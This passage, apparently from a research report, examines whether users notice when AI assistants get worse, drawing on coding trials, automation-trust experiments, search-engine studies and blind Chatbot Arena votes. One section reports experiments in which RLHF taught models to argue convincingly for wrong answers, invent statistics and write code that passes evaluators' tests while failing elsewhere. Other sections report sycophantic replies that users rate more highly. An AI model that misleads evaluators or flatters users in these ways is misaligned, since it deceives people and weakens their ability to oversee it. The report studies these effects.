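The programmers had some ability to judge time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with how long those tasks took, both with and without AI. They also noticed some of the AI's faults. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. But they could not observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. They also had to add up many small gains and losses over a couple of hours, and some said that working with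 AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster.

The trial measured time rather than the quality of answers, and its setting was unusual because the programmers worked on large, mature projects they already knew very well. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The same programmer could believe that models from a few months earlier had caused a slowdown, but found this much harder to believe of newer ones.

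A follow-up weakly supports that doubt. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning group and 4% less for the new one, but both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the effect, but believes that AI was by then speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025.

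The slowdown is therefore a finding about the tools of early 2025. It is less clear whether people still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. People can work faster without producing much more value if they spend the saved time on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they corrected, or overcorrected, for the bias found in the 2025 trial.

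Large real gains from AI coding tools are plausible by now. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred from this that the tools had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). Some colleagues at METR disagree, and the estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that both measured the effect of AI on a group of programmers and asked the same people to estimate it. It is therefore unknown how far programmers misjudge the effect of current tools.

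*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured both how people rated flattering answers and how those answers affected them. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a conflict with another person and read an AI's reply to it. When the reply was sycophantic, they rated its quality 0.63 points higher, from a baseline of about 4.9. Their trust in the AI's performance rose by 0.46 points and their wish to use it again by 0.82. Their conviction that they were in the right rose by 2.08 points, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1.34.

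Participants may have given the higher ratings because they didn't notice the flattery, or because they noticed it and liked it. People can notice heavy flattery, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Mild flattery in advice about a quarrel is harder to notice, because the user has no correct answer to compare it with and the AI has heard only one side. In either case, ratings may go up when an assistant becomes somewhat more sycophantic.

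### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Such preferences also affect how models learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the model trains to score well with it. If the judges have a weakness, the model can learn to exploit it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that, in a set of such judgements published by Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

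*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to recognise. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and another wrote programs. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether a model had had this training. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer as right.

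| Task and source of feedback | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, feedback on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general feedback from a public chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly improved at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces figures showing that, with the general feedback, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models improved and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

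A change like this could hide a real decline. Suppose an assistant's share of good answers falls from 80% to 75%, and its users recognise wrong answers at the rates in the first row of the table, 59% before the change and 35% after it. The share of all answers that users recognise as bad then falls from 11.8% to 8.7%, so the assistant looks better to them even though it has become worse.

The experiment's measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Its models had seven billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant has, and the evaluators had limited time. For the programming task, the researchers lacked enough human judgements to train on, so they imitated the students' checks by rewarding code that passed the two simplest available tests. This came close to teaching the model to pass the students' inspection. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern on another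 task. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top satisfaction score, and in a marketplace scenario the answers contained more empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unsupported claims. These results show how often such language occurred, but not how many readers would have recognised it.

In a more recent experiment, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) tested whether people would notice if the answer they had just chosen was swapped for another. Fifty participants picked the better answer from pairs of AI answers, then explained each choice on a new page that showed the chosen answer again. On four trials per participant, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants detected only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

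One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant defended that answer as "specific and accurate".

Many of the pairs may have been close in quality, and participants had little reason to remember either text. The experiment therefore shows more about how weakly people hold on to a preference between unfamiliar answers than about how well they judge errors. Weakly held preferences still matter for detecting a decline, because a user who says last month's answers were better is comparing from memory over a much longer gap.

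Wu's results also support the caution about silent users. When asked at the end, some participants described the swap although they had not reported it at the time, and nine of them had not reported any swap. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Some may have worked it out only when the final questions prompted them, but others may have noticed something odd earlier and carried on without reporting it.

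### Faults that leave a trace

People are best at noticing faults they can check without outside knowledge, most clearly when a program crashes. Among the ten most common subjects in the WildChat conversations, software development had the strongest link to visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest that this is because programmers can easily verify the output and are also more inclined to challenge it.

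Code that runs can still be wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the wrong programs that the model wrote before training typically failed an evaluator's first test. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests but failed on other inputs. The programs were also harder to read because the model split its code into fewer functions, so evaluators relied even more on tests that the code could pass. A coding assistant that got worse in this way would produce fewer crashes and more bugs that turn up weeks later.

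People notice a contradiction more easily when the conflicting statements are close together. Before training, the question-answering model often began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators easily caught this. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Contradictions are harder to catch when the statements are many messages apart. Potts and Sudhof found conversations in which the AI reversed an earlier statement without comment and the user did not react. These cases overlapped with confident factual errors more often than chance would predict.

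Whether readers notice an omission depends on what they can compare the answer with. The participants who read about Nixon could suspect that there was more to say, and someone who asks for five recipes can count them. But users can miss an omission in a long answer even when they wrote the list of requirements. Potts and Sudhof illustrate a mixed failure with a user who corrects a factual error but misses that the AI has dropped one of the requirements.

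Some faults are much harder to see from the answer alone: a false statement in good prose, a link to a page that does not support the claim, advice that takes the user's side, and a competent answer to a slightly different question. Potts and Sudhof found the last of these especially in creative writing. Users discover such faults when they check elsewhere or when acting on the answer goes wrong. By then they may not connect the problem with the assistant, let alone with a change to it. An update that makes the assistant's code fail more often is therefore likely to bring complaints within hours, while one that makes factual answers less accurate by the same amount may bring hardly any.

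## What studies of automation and search engines found

Psychologists have used simulated factories and cockpits for decades to study how people judge whether a machine is still doing its job, and search companies have tested worse results on real users. Participants in the simulator studies could usually find out whether the machine had been right, but people who use search engines and chatbots often never do.

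### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of earlier research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on or acting on a chatbot's answer. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, and someone who distrusts a chatbot may still use it because the alternative is more work.

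Calibration is how well a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

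Lee and See also use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution matters most for noticing a decline. Someone whose trust suits a chatbot that is right 80% of the time will overtrust it if its accuracy falls to 60%, unless their trust falls too. Complacency means monitoring a machine too loosely to catch its failures.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes several ways calibration can fail even when people get feedback. Their stated belief about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on it. If someone lowers their opinion of a chatbot but keeps using it as before, a record of their usage would not show that they had noticed the decline.

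### Sudden faults and slow adjustment

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose two pumps and heater they could control by hand or leave to the automation. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault, then recovered.

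Lee and Moray described these changes with a model in which trust depends on its own previous level, on the plant's output and on whether a fault has occurred. In simplified form,

$$T_t = a\,T_{t-1} + b\,P_t - c\,F_t,$$

where $T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, $P_t$ is output, and $F_t$ is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old trust carries over. Suppose that $a$ is 0.8. About half the effect of a single fault is then gone three trials later. A lasting drop in output also takes about three trials to have half of its eventual effect. In a thesis from the same year, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults on trust were spread over several trials.

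If the model holds for chatbots, one obvious blunder should cause a sharp loss of trust that fades if the next answers are good. A gradual decline has no single event like a pump fault, so it can lower trust only slowly, through poorer output. Participants in the plant could see that output, but chatbot users see the decline only to the extent that they recognise bad answers.

Later studies mostly found the same dip and recovery. In experiments on automated driving, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that trust grew over the first interactions, fell after a malfunction and recovered as the drive went on. When the system was more transparent, trust did not dip. This suggests users might forgive a fault more easily if the provider explains it.

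But trust does not always recover. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which an automated aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials, yet participants' trust in it kept falling. Another group started with a fully reliable aid that declined to 50%, and their trust started high and fell with it. People can therefore notice a gradual decline if it is large enough, but may not regain trust in a machine that improves after a bad start. A user who gave up on a chatbot during a bad month may still call it bad after the provider has fixed it.

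### The errors that cost most trust

Trust also depends on which errors people see. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found that people lose trust in an automated aid when it fails at tasks they can easily do themselves. Judging another person this way is reasonable, because someone who cannot do easy sums probably cannot do hard ones, but it is less reasonable with language models, which can fail at easy tasks and still do well at hard ones.

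Yang and colleagues found weaker evidence for a related effect. Their 75 participants looked at pictures and later had to pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they made a first choice, received a suggestion from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid. Errors by the aid lowered trust more than correct suggestions raised it. Errors lowered trust more when the final choice was also wrong, and marginally more when the participant's first choice had been right. Correct suggestions raised trust more when the first choice had been wrong.

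These reactions make some errors matter more to users than others. Users lose more trust in a chatbot when they follow its wrong advice and get into trouble than when they ignore the same wrong advice. A programmer may hardly react to a subtle mistake in a hard problem but be dismayed when the assistant miscounts the items in a list.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified for a military or social media task. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, the end or a random point. Average trust was 3.11 out of 5 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. When the mistake came last, trust was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. The individual comparisons were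 significant only for the military task, where participants had more reason to fear a mistake.

The participants who saw an error had all used equally accurate AIs, but their trust differed because of what the error was and when it occurred. A chatbot user who has just seen an absurd answer may therefore report a decline even though the error rate has not changed. Someone who saw the same answer two weeks ago, and good answers since, may not report a decline.

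Some people also stop using a machine after seeing it make an error, even when they would do better to keep it. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found this reaction, known as algorithm aversion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, note that other research has found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people trust machines too much. Because aversion occurs only when people see the error, they are likely to react strongly to code that crashes and very little to a false date in a fluent paragraph.

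### Checking less, and noticing a silent decline

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch the failures of a machine they are supposed to monitor. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, forty participants did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it caught was constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

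After about 20 minutes, participants caught far fewer of an automated routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in either case.

Predictability and competing work seem to have mattered more than quality in this result, though people often take it to mean that good service makes users careless. The comparison was between constant and varying reliability, and the constant condition included a routine that was never very good. Many chatbot users are in a similar position because they read answers while trying to finish something else. After months of steady service, they may check too little to notice when it gets worse.

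The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Professionals who use a chatbot every day may know better what a good answer looks like, but this knowledge helps only when they read closely.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how well people notice a decline when they do check. Sixty participants inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They first learned how reliable the aid was, usually in 60 trials. Over the next 100 trials, they checked each result and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. Its accuracy, which started at 75% or 90%, had either stayed the same or silently fallen by 5 or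 10 percentage points. Each participant completed 12 such scenarios.

The fitted model that Tan and colleagues published makes it possible to calculate how often a typical participant would have reported a decline:

| Starting accuracy and trials seen | No decline | 5-point decline | 10-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, after 20 trials | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 75%, after 100 trials | 31% | 68% | 91% |
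| 90%, after 20 trials | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 90%, after 100 trials | 9% | 55% | 94% |

After 20 trials, hardly anyone would have reported even a 10-point decline. After 100, most would have, but many would also have raised false alarms. Half of participants would have reported a failure after 100 trials if the aid that started at 75% had declined by 2.5 points, or if the one that started at 90% had declined by 4.6 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reliable start makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance.

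The thresholds alone make participants with the 75% aid look more perceptive than they were, because about a third of them would have reported a failure even if nothing had changed. For a five-point decline after 100 trials, sensitivity ($d'$) comes to about 1.0 for the 75% aid and 1.5 for the 90% aid. Participants with the 90% aid were more reluctant to report a decline, but they were better at telling a real decline from none, because a fall from 90% to 85% makes errors 1.5 times as common, while a fall from 75% to 70% makes them only 1.2 times as common.

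As chatbots improve, a five-point decline should likewise become easier to notice for someone who recognises the errors. This advantage shrinks if users become complacent and check a better chatbot's answers less. Tan and colleagues could not observe complacency because their participants had to check every result.

Participants also differed greatly in how readily they reported a failure. When the aid's reliability stayed at 75%, a participant one standard deviation more ready to report than average would have had a 75% chance of raising a false alarm within 100 trials, compared with 6% for a participant one standard deviation less ready than average. If chatbot users differ as much, the first to complain may be those who need the least evidence.

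### Advisers that turn wrong

Chatbot users often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they cannot check the response as easily as a smartphone inspector can check the aid by looking at the screen. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in conversations with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the model and could change their answers. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

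On the first four questions, the model was always right, always wrong or, in the first two experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
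|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure participants, told the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure participants, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, not told | 38% | 48% |

When participants did not have the correct answers, the model's record made no measurable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. When they had the answers, they learned to rely less on a model that kept being wrong, though 61% of those who were unsure still followed it. Trust started high and fell when participants saw evidence against the model.

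The third experiment, with 420 participants, comes closest to a silent decline. On the fifth question, the model always argued for a wrong answer. Participants had already answered that question correctly and were, on average, 95% sure of their answer. The helpful model had been right on the first four questions. It persuaded 67% of its users to give up their correct answer if they had seen confirmation that it had been right before, and 38% if they had not.

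Feedback therefore protected people from an adviser that had always been wrong, but made them more likely to follow a good one when it first went wrong. This suggests that users who have checked a chatbot many times and found it right may be especially likely to accept wrong answers just after its quality declines. They would need to keep checking to notice the change.

Participants could distinguish false answers from correct ones to some extent. On the first question, before the model had a track record, they adopted 84% of the correct answers it argued for against their own view and 57% of the false ones (the first two experiments combined). This first question was one they had felt sure about. In both experiments, the difference disappeared on the final question, which they knew least about.

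Some participants may also have noticed more than their choices showed. In the experiment without feedback, they rated how often the model had been incorrect at 3.0 out of 7 when it had always been right and 4.0 when it had always been wrong. Yet on the last question they followed the advice of both versions about equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have vaguely sensed that the model was unreliable, but not strongly enough to change what they did. They also suggest that participants may have based their ratings on how often they had followed the model's advice.

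Chatbot advice may also be harder to judge than the output of the aids in older experiments because a chatbot, unlike an automated alarm, can explain why it is supposedly right and answer objections. In the third experiment, a conversation persuaded 42% of participants on the last question, while a message that only named the answer persuaded 17%.

The setting exaggerates some of this. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to use false information, whereas an ordinary assistant is not told to argue for wrong answers. Participants were students who had little at stake and only five conversations with the model. The model was also right on every question except the last, so the experiment shows how people treat a first bad answer, but not how long they would take to notice a chatbot that gets a few more questions wrong each week.

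*Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that people can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy through repeated use. Participants saw an AI's advice along with its confidence. For some, the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and for others, higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In every condition, participants became more accurate over repeated trials. Together with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this suggests that when chatbot users miss a decline in answer quality, it is usually because they lack evidence about which answers were wrong, and less often because they can't learn from that evidence.

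### Worse search results

Search engines resemble chatbots more closely than a simulated industrial plant does. Millions of people ask their own questions without a set of correct answers to check the results against, and the provider can measure what they do next.

In 2020, Google studied what would happen if the quality of its search results fell. The study became evidence in the US antitrust case against the company, which Judge Amit Mehta decided in August 2024. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the study found that Google could degrade its search product without losing revenue. Mehta treated this finding, along with Google's admission that it changes its product without worrying that users will go elsewhere, as a sign of monopoly power. The plaintiffs had made a related argument in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings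 of Fact* (2024), where they cited Google's user experiments under the heading that a search monopolist could keep quality significantly below the competitive level.

The judge asked whether users would leave, not whether they would notice the decline in quality. Users who notice it but see no good alternative bring in the same revenue as users who don't notice. If the judge was right that Google had monopoly power, its revenue is an especially poor measure of whether users notice.

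Kohavi and colleagues (2012) reported that when a serious fault in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users poor results, both queries and revenue rose. Bing therefore appeared to have improved by those two measures. People who did not find what they wanted probably searched again, and advertisements probably became more attractive next to poor results.

Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years, disputed that search companies can benefit from worse results. In posts from May 2025 that Search Engine Roundtable collected, Moulton wrote, "When search results are worse, people attempt fewer tasks." Moulton had personally measured this and thought the judge had mistaken large effects for small ones. Google also tries to count extra searches needed for the same task as a negative.

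Moulton gave no figures and had a reason to defend Google as its employee. The reply also does not rebut the court's finding about revenue, because Google keeps its search and advertising staff apart and Moulton never learned how the experiments affected advertising income.

The results from Bing and Moulton's account can both be true. The number of searches a person makes is

$$Q = N \times s,$$

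where $N$ is the number of tasks they attempt and $s$ is the number of searches per task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone normally attempts 10 tasks a week and needs two searches for each, which makes 20. If worse results cut this to nine tasks but raise the searches per task to 2.5, the total rises to 22.5. The company records 12.5% more searches from a person who is getting less done. Over a longer period, the number of tasks may keep falling until the total falls as well. Moulton likewise noted that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions.

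Chatbot usage and revenue are also unreliable measures of answer quality. A user who has to rephrase a request three times sends more messages than one who gets a good answer at once. A monthly subscriber brings in the same revenue until they cancel, however bad the answers are. A long conversation may mean that the user is interested or that they are still trying to get what they asked for.

Continued use is weak evidence that nobody noticed a decline. Users may notice but stay because the assistant is still useful, switching is inconvenient or competitors are no better. They may also check more answers or stop using it for important work, which a count of messages would not show. A lack of complaints after a chatbot fails is similarly hard to interpret.

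A fall in use is also ambiguous, because people who get poor answers may gradually ask less without concluding that the assistant has changed. In that case, the drop in tasks that Moulton found would be a real response to lower quality, but not evidence that users had detected it. To learn whether they had, a provider would have to ask people what they had noticed, including some whose service had not changed. Moulton attributed 20 years of complaints that Google has got worse mostly to rising expectations, but granted that many individual complaints contain a good deal of truth.

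## Rising standards and the effect of expectations

The rising expectations that Moulton blamed for complaints about Google could also cause complaints about chatbots. Someone who was amazed in 2023 that a program could write a cover letter may now have a higher standard and find the same letter stale. They may then take their memory of being amazed as evidence that the old letters were better, even though the answers have not changed.

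If users' standards keep rising, the same answers look worse to them every month, and they can wrongly conclude that quality has dropped. A chance run of bad answers can also cause a false alarm, but its effect evens out over time.

### Where a standard comes from

Psychologists and marketing researchers have two well-known accounts of how such a standard moves. In expectation-confirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in 1980 and Anol Bhattacherjee later applied to computer systems, people compare a product's performance with what they expected. They are satisfied if it does at least as well, and falling short affects them more than exceeding expectations does. Researchers who use the theory usually measure users' expectations of only the system being used.

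According to the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge each thing against a reference level formed by everything similar they have experienced. Someone who gets a better AI assistant at work may therefore become unhappy with the one at home, even though it is as good as before. If all assistants keep improving, satisfaction can stay flat, an effect that Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called a hedonic treadmill.

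The average rating of an unchanged product can also fall without anyone changing their mind, because early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do. To separate these explanations, researchers need people to judge an unchanged product over a long period without knowing which product it is.

### Blind votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found nearly these conditions in the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request and gets answers from two anonymous models. (They are a different group from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of GPT-4.) The visitor votes that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad, and sees the models' names only after voting, so each vote is a blind comparison.

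The researchers kept only votes between frozen models, which are supposed to stay the same throughout. These were either models with published weights or dated versions that companies offer as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those two periods, the share rose for every pair, and it rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The pairs included some of the strongest models of 2023 as well as small open ones.

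The models on the site improved greatly over the same months. Going by the site's ratings, a typical model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of all votes in August 2024, up from 19.4% in May 2023. By this measure, visitors judged answers more harshly, by enough to offset the whole improvement.

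Few pairs stayed on the site long enough to show the full trend alone. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair the site had offered for only about two months. The overall trend therefore combines many short, overlapping stretches. Among pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

### A higher bar with the same ranking

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with a simple model. The answers have qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, as the voter perceives them, and the voter has a threshold $r$, the lowest quality they will accept. The voter rejects both answers if

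$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose that the answers are worth 6 and 5 to the voter. At a threshold of 5.5, the answer worth 6 wins. At a threshold of 6.5, the voter rejects both, although the ranking of the two answers is the same as before.

The votes from 2024 fit this pattern. When voters picked a winner between models of clearly different strength, they chose the stronger one 66.5% of the time, and this share showed no trend from January to August. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 percentage points. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share of wins would have drifted towards 50%. It would also have fallen if only the stronger models had got worse.

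However, a change that made both models' answers worse, such as harder requests, could have left the ranking unchanged. The ranking was also less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell during the first few months, but the site had few votes then.

Ties fit the simple model less well. A higher threshold should turn some ties into rejections, since two equally good answers can both fall below it. But the share of ties stayed flat, and the extra rejections were matched by a fall in votes with a winner. Some votes that would once have had a winner may have become ties while some ties became rejections, but this would not be visible in the monthly totals.

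### Requests, servers, web page and voters

Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked whether something other than the voters' judgement could explain the trend. The table shows how fast the share of "both are bad" votes rose in some of these checks, always for the same pair of models.

| Votes compared | Rise, in points a month |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of requests | 1.63 |
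| Easy requests in English, with a single message | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods between changes to the web page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

People may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do, moving from tidying e-mails to tax questions, for example. The researchers adjusted for this using difficulty labels that an AI model had given every request according to the same written criteria, and the trend barely changed. But the records do not include the requests themselves, and everything the researchers knew about the requests and conversations explained only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair.

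They therefore calculated how much unrecorded differences between requests would have to matter to account for the whole trend. If these differences were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation, roughly twelve times as much as the recorded features explain alone. Harder requests seem unlikely to have caused the whole rise, though they may well have caused some of it.

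A frozen model can also answer differently if its provider changes the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. Ristea and Mavroudis's 2026 count of changing system labels included dated OpenAI names. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for such changes in answer length and found it stable in only 8 of the 40 models they checked. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 shrank by about 4% a month. The trend was weaker among the stable models, but these were different models, judged at different times.

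Of the 18 frozen models with the most votes over at least four months, 17 had a clear rise in "both are bad" votes, which is better evidence that the models themselves did not cause the trend. The researchers then estimated how harshly users voted overall each month, using only pairs that did not include the model in question, and subtracted that estimate. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Separate changes by many companies are unlikely to have produced such a uniform rise, but harder requests could have.

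The website changed 56 times during the period, but the share of rejections also rose between the changes. In the last week of the data, traffic surged and rejections jumped. Without that week, the trend was a rise of 1.56 points a month.

Individual voters became harsher, so the change was not only due to the site attracting more critical visitors. The researchers could follow 24,508 voters for at least a month. These voters made up 6% of the total but cast 29% of the votes, and their rejections rose slightly faster than the overall figure. The later newcomers arrived, the more likely they were to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. This fits adaptation-level theory, because people who first came to the site in 2024 had probably already got used to better AI elsewhere. They may also have been a different sort of person from those who came in 2023.

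The site identified visitors by network address, so the "same voter" could be several people in a family or office who shared one address. Someone who changed networks would look like a new voter. Some of the change within a voter may therefore come from different people voting.

Voters' standards seem to change slowly. After a vote that happened to include a strong model, people were no harsher on the next pair. Chen, Zheng and Zhu take this as a sign that voters' standards reflect their experience over a long time, but they could not observe which other assistants the voters used. The average strength of the models on the site also rose over time and was almost perfectly correlated with the date, so the data cannot show that better AI caused the harsher votes. Anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public scepticism about AI, would fit the data equally well.

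Votes also cannot show whether people demanded more or looked more closely. Suppose the voter in the earlier example keeps the threshold of 5.5 but has learned to spot padding and invented sources, and now rates the same two answers 5 and 4. The voter again rejects both. Like a voter whose threshold has risen, this one would be wrong to say that the model had declined. But the faults were there all along, and a voter who can spot them would be better placed to notice a real decline later.

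The data end in August 2024 and come from people who like comparing AI models. It is unknown whether standards have kept rising at the same pace since then, or how fast they rise among people who use one assistant and rarely think about others.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o without their names

Arena voters did not know which model they were judging, but ChatGPT users usually do, and they have often heard claims about it. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it presented the model as the best option for both quick answers and deep thinking, so that users would no longer have to choose between models. OpenAI also said the model made up facts far less often. Many users complained that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, the model they were used to.

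Expectation-confirmation theory could explain some of this anger even if GPT-5 was the better model, because the promises had set a high standard. But the theory alone cannot show how much of the anger came from the promises rather than the answers. A blind comparison helps separate the two by hiding the model's name from users.

A user known online as @flowersslop built a website for comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat, visitors saw pairs of answers to the same prompts, chose the ones they preferred, and then learned which model they had favoured. Among those who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5, but many had preferred GPT-4o.

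These results are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post the result, and someone who had loudly defended GPT-4o might not want to announce a preference for GPT-5. The test also left out much of what users were arguing about. According to its creator, quoted in First AI Movers, it used a non-thinking version of GPT-5, and both models had instructions to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise people could easily tell them apart. That made the test more blind but removed some of the differences in style that people may have cared about.

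Surge AI, a company that collects human judgements of AI answers, ran a more controlled test. Evaluators talked to GPT-4o and GPT-5 at once under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", assigned at random for each conversation. They rated aspects of each model's personality, such as tone and emotional intelligence, explained their ratings and gave an overall preference. *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy* (Heiner) reported a slight preference for GPT-4o among 490 evaluators in 850 conversations. Evaluators tended to like GPT-4o's friendly, sycophantic style, while GPT-5 came across as more professional and balanced.

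The two tests' results lean in opposite directions, and neither test measured whether the answers were correct. But some people preferred GPT-4o without seeing its name, so nostalgia and disappointed expectations cannot explain every complaint. A user who found GPT-5 cold may have been describing a real difference in tone. Whether that made GPT-5 worse depends on whether the task calls for warmth.

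Blind tests of a few short answers also miss the reasonable complaints of people whose own prompts worked better with GPT-4o.

### What a label changes

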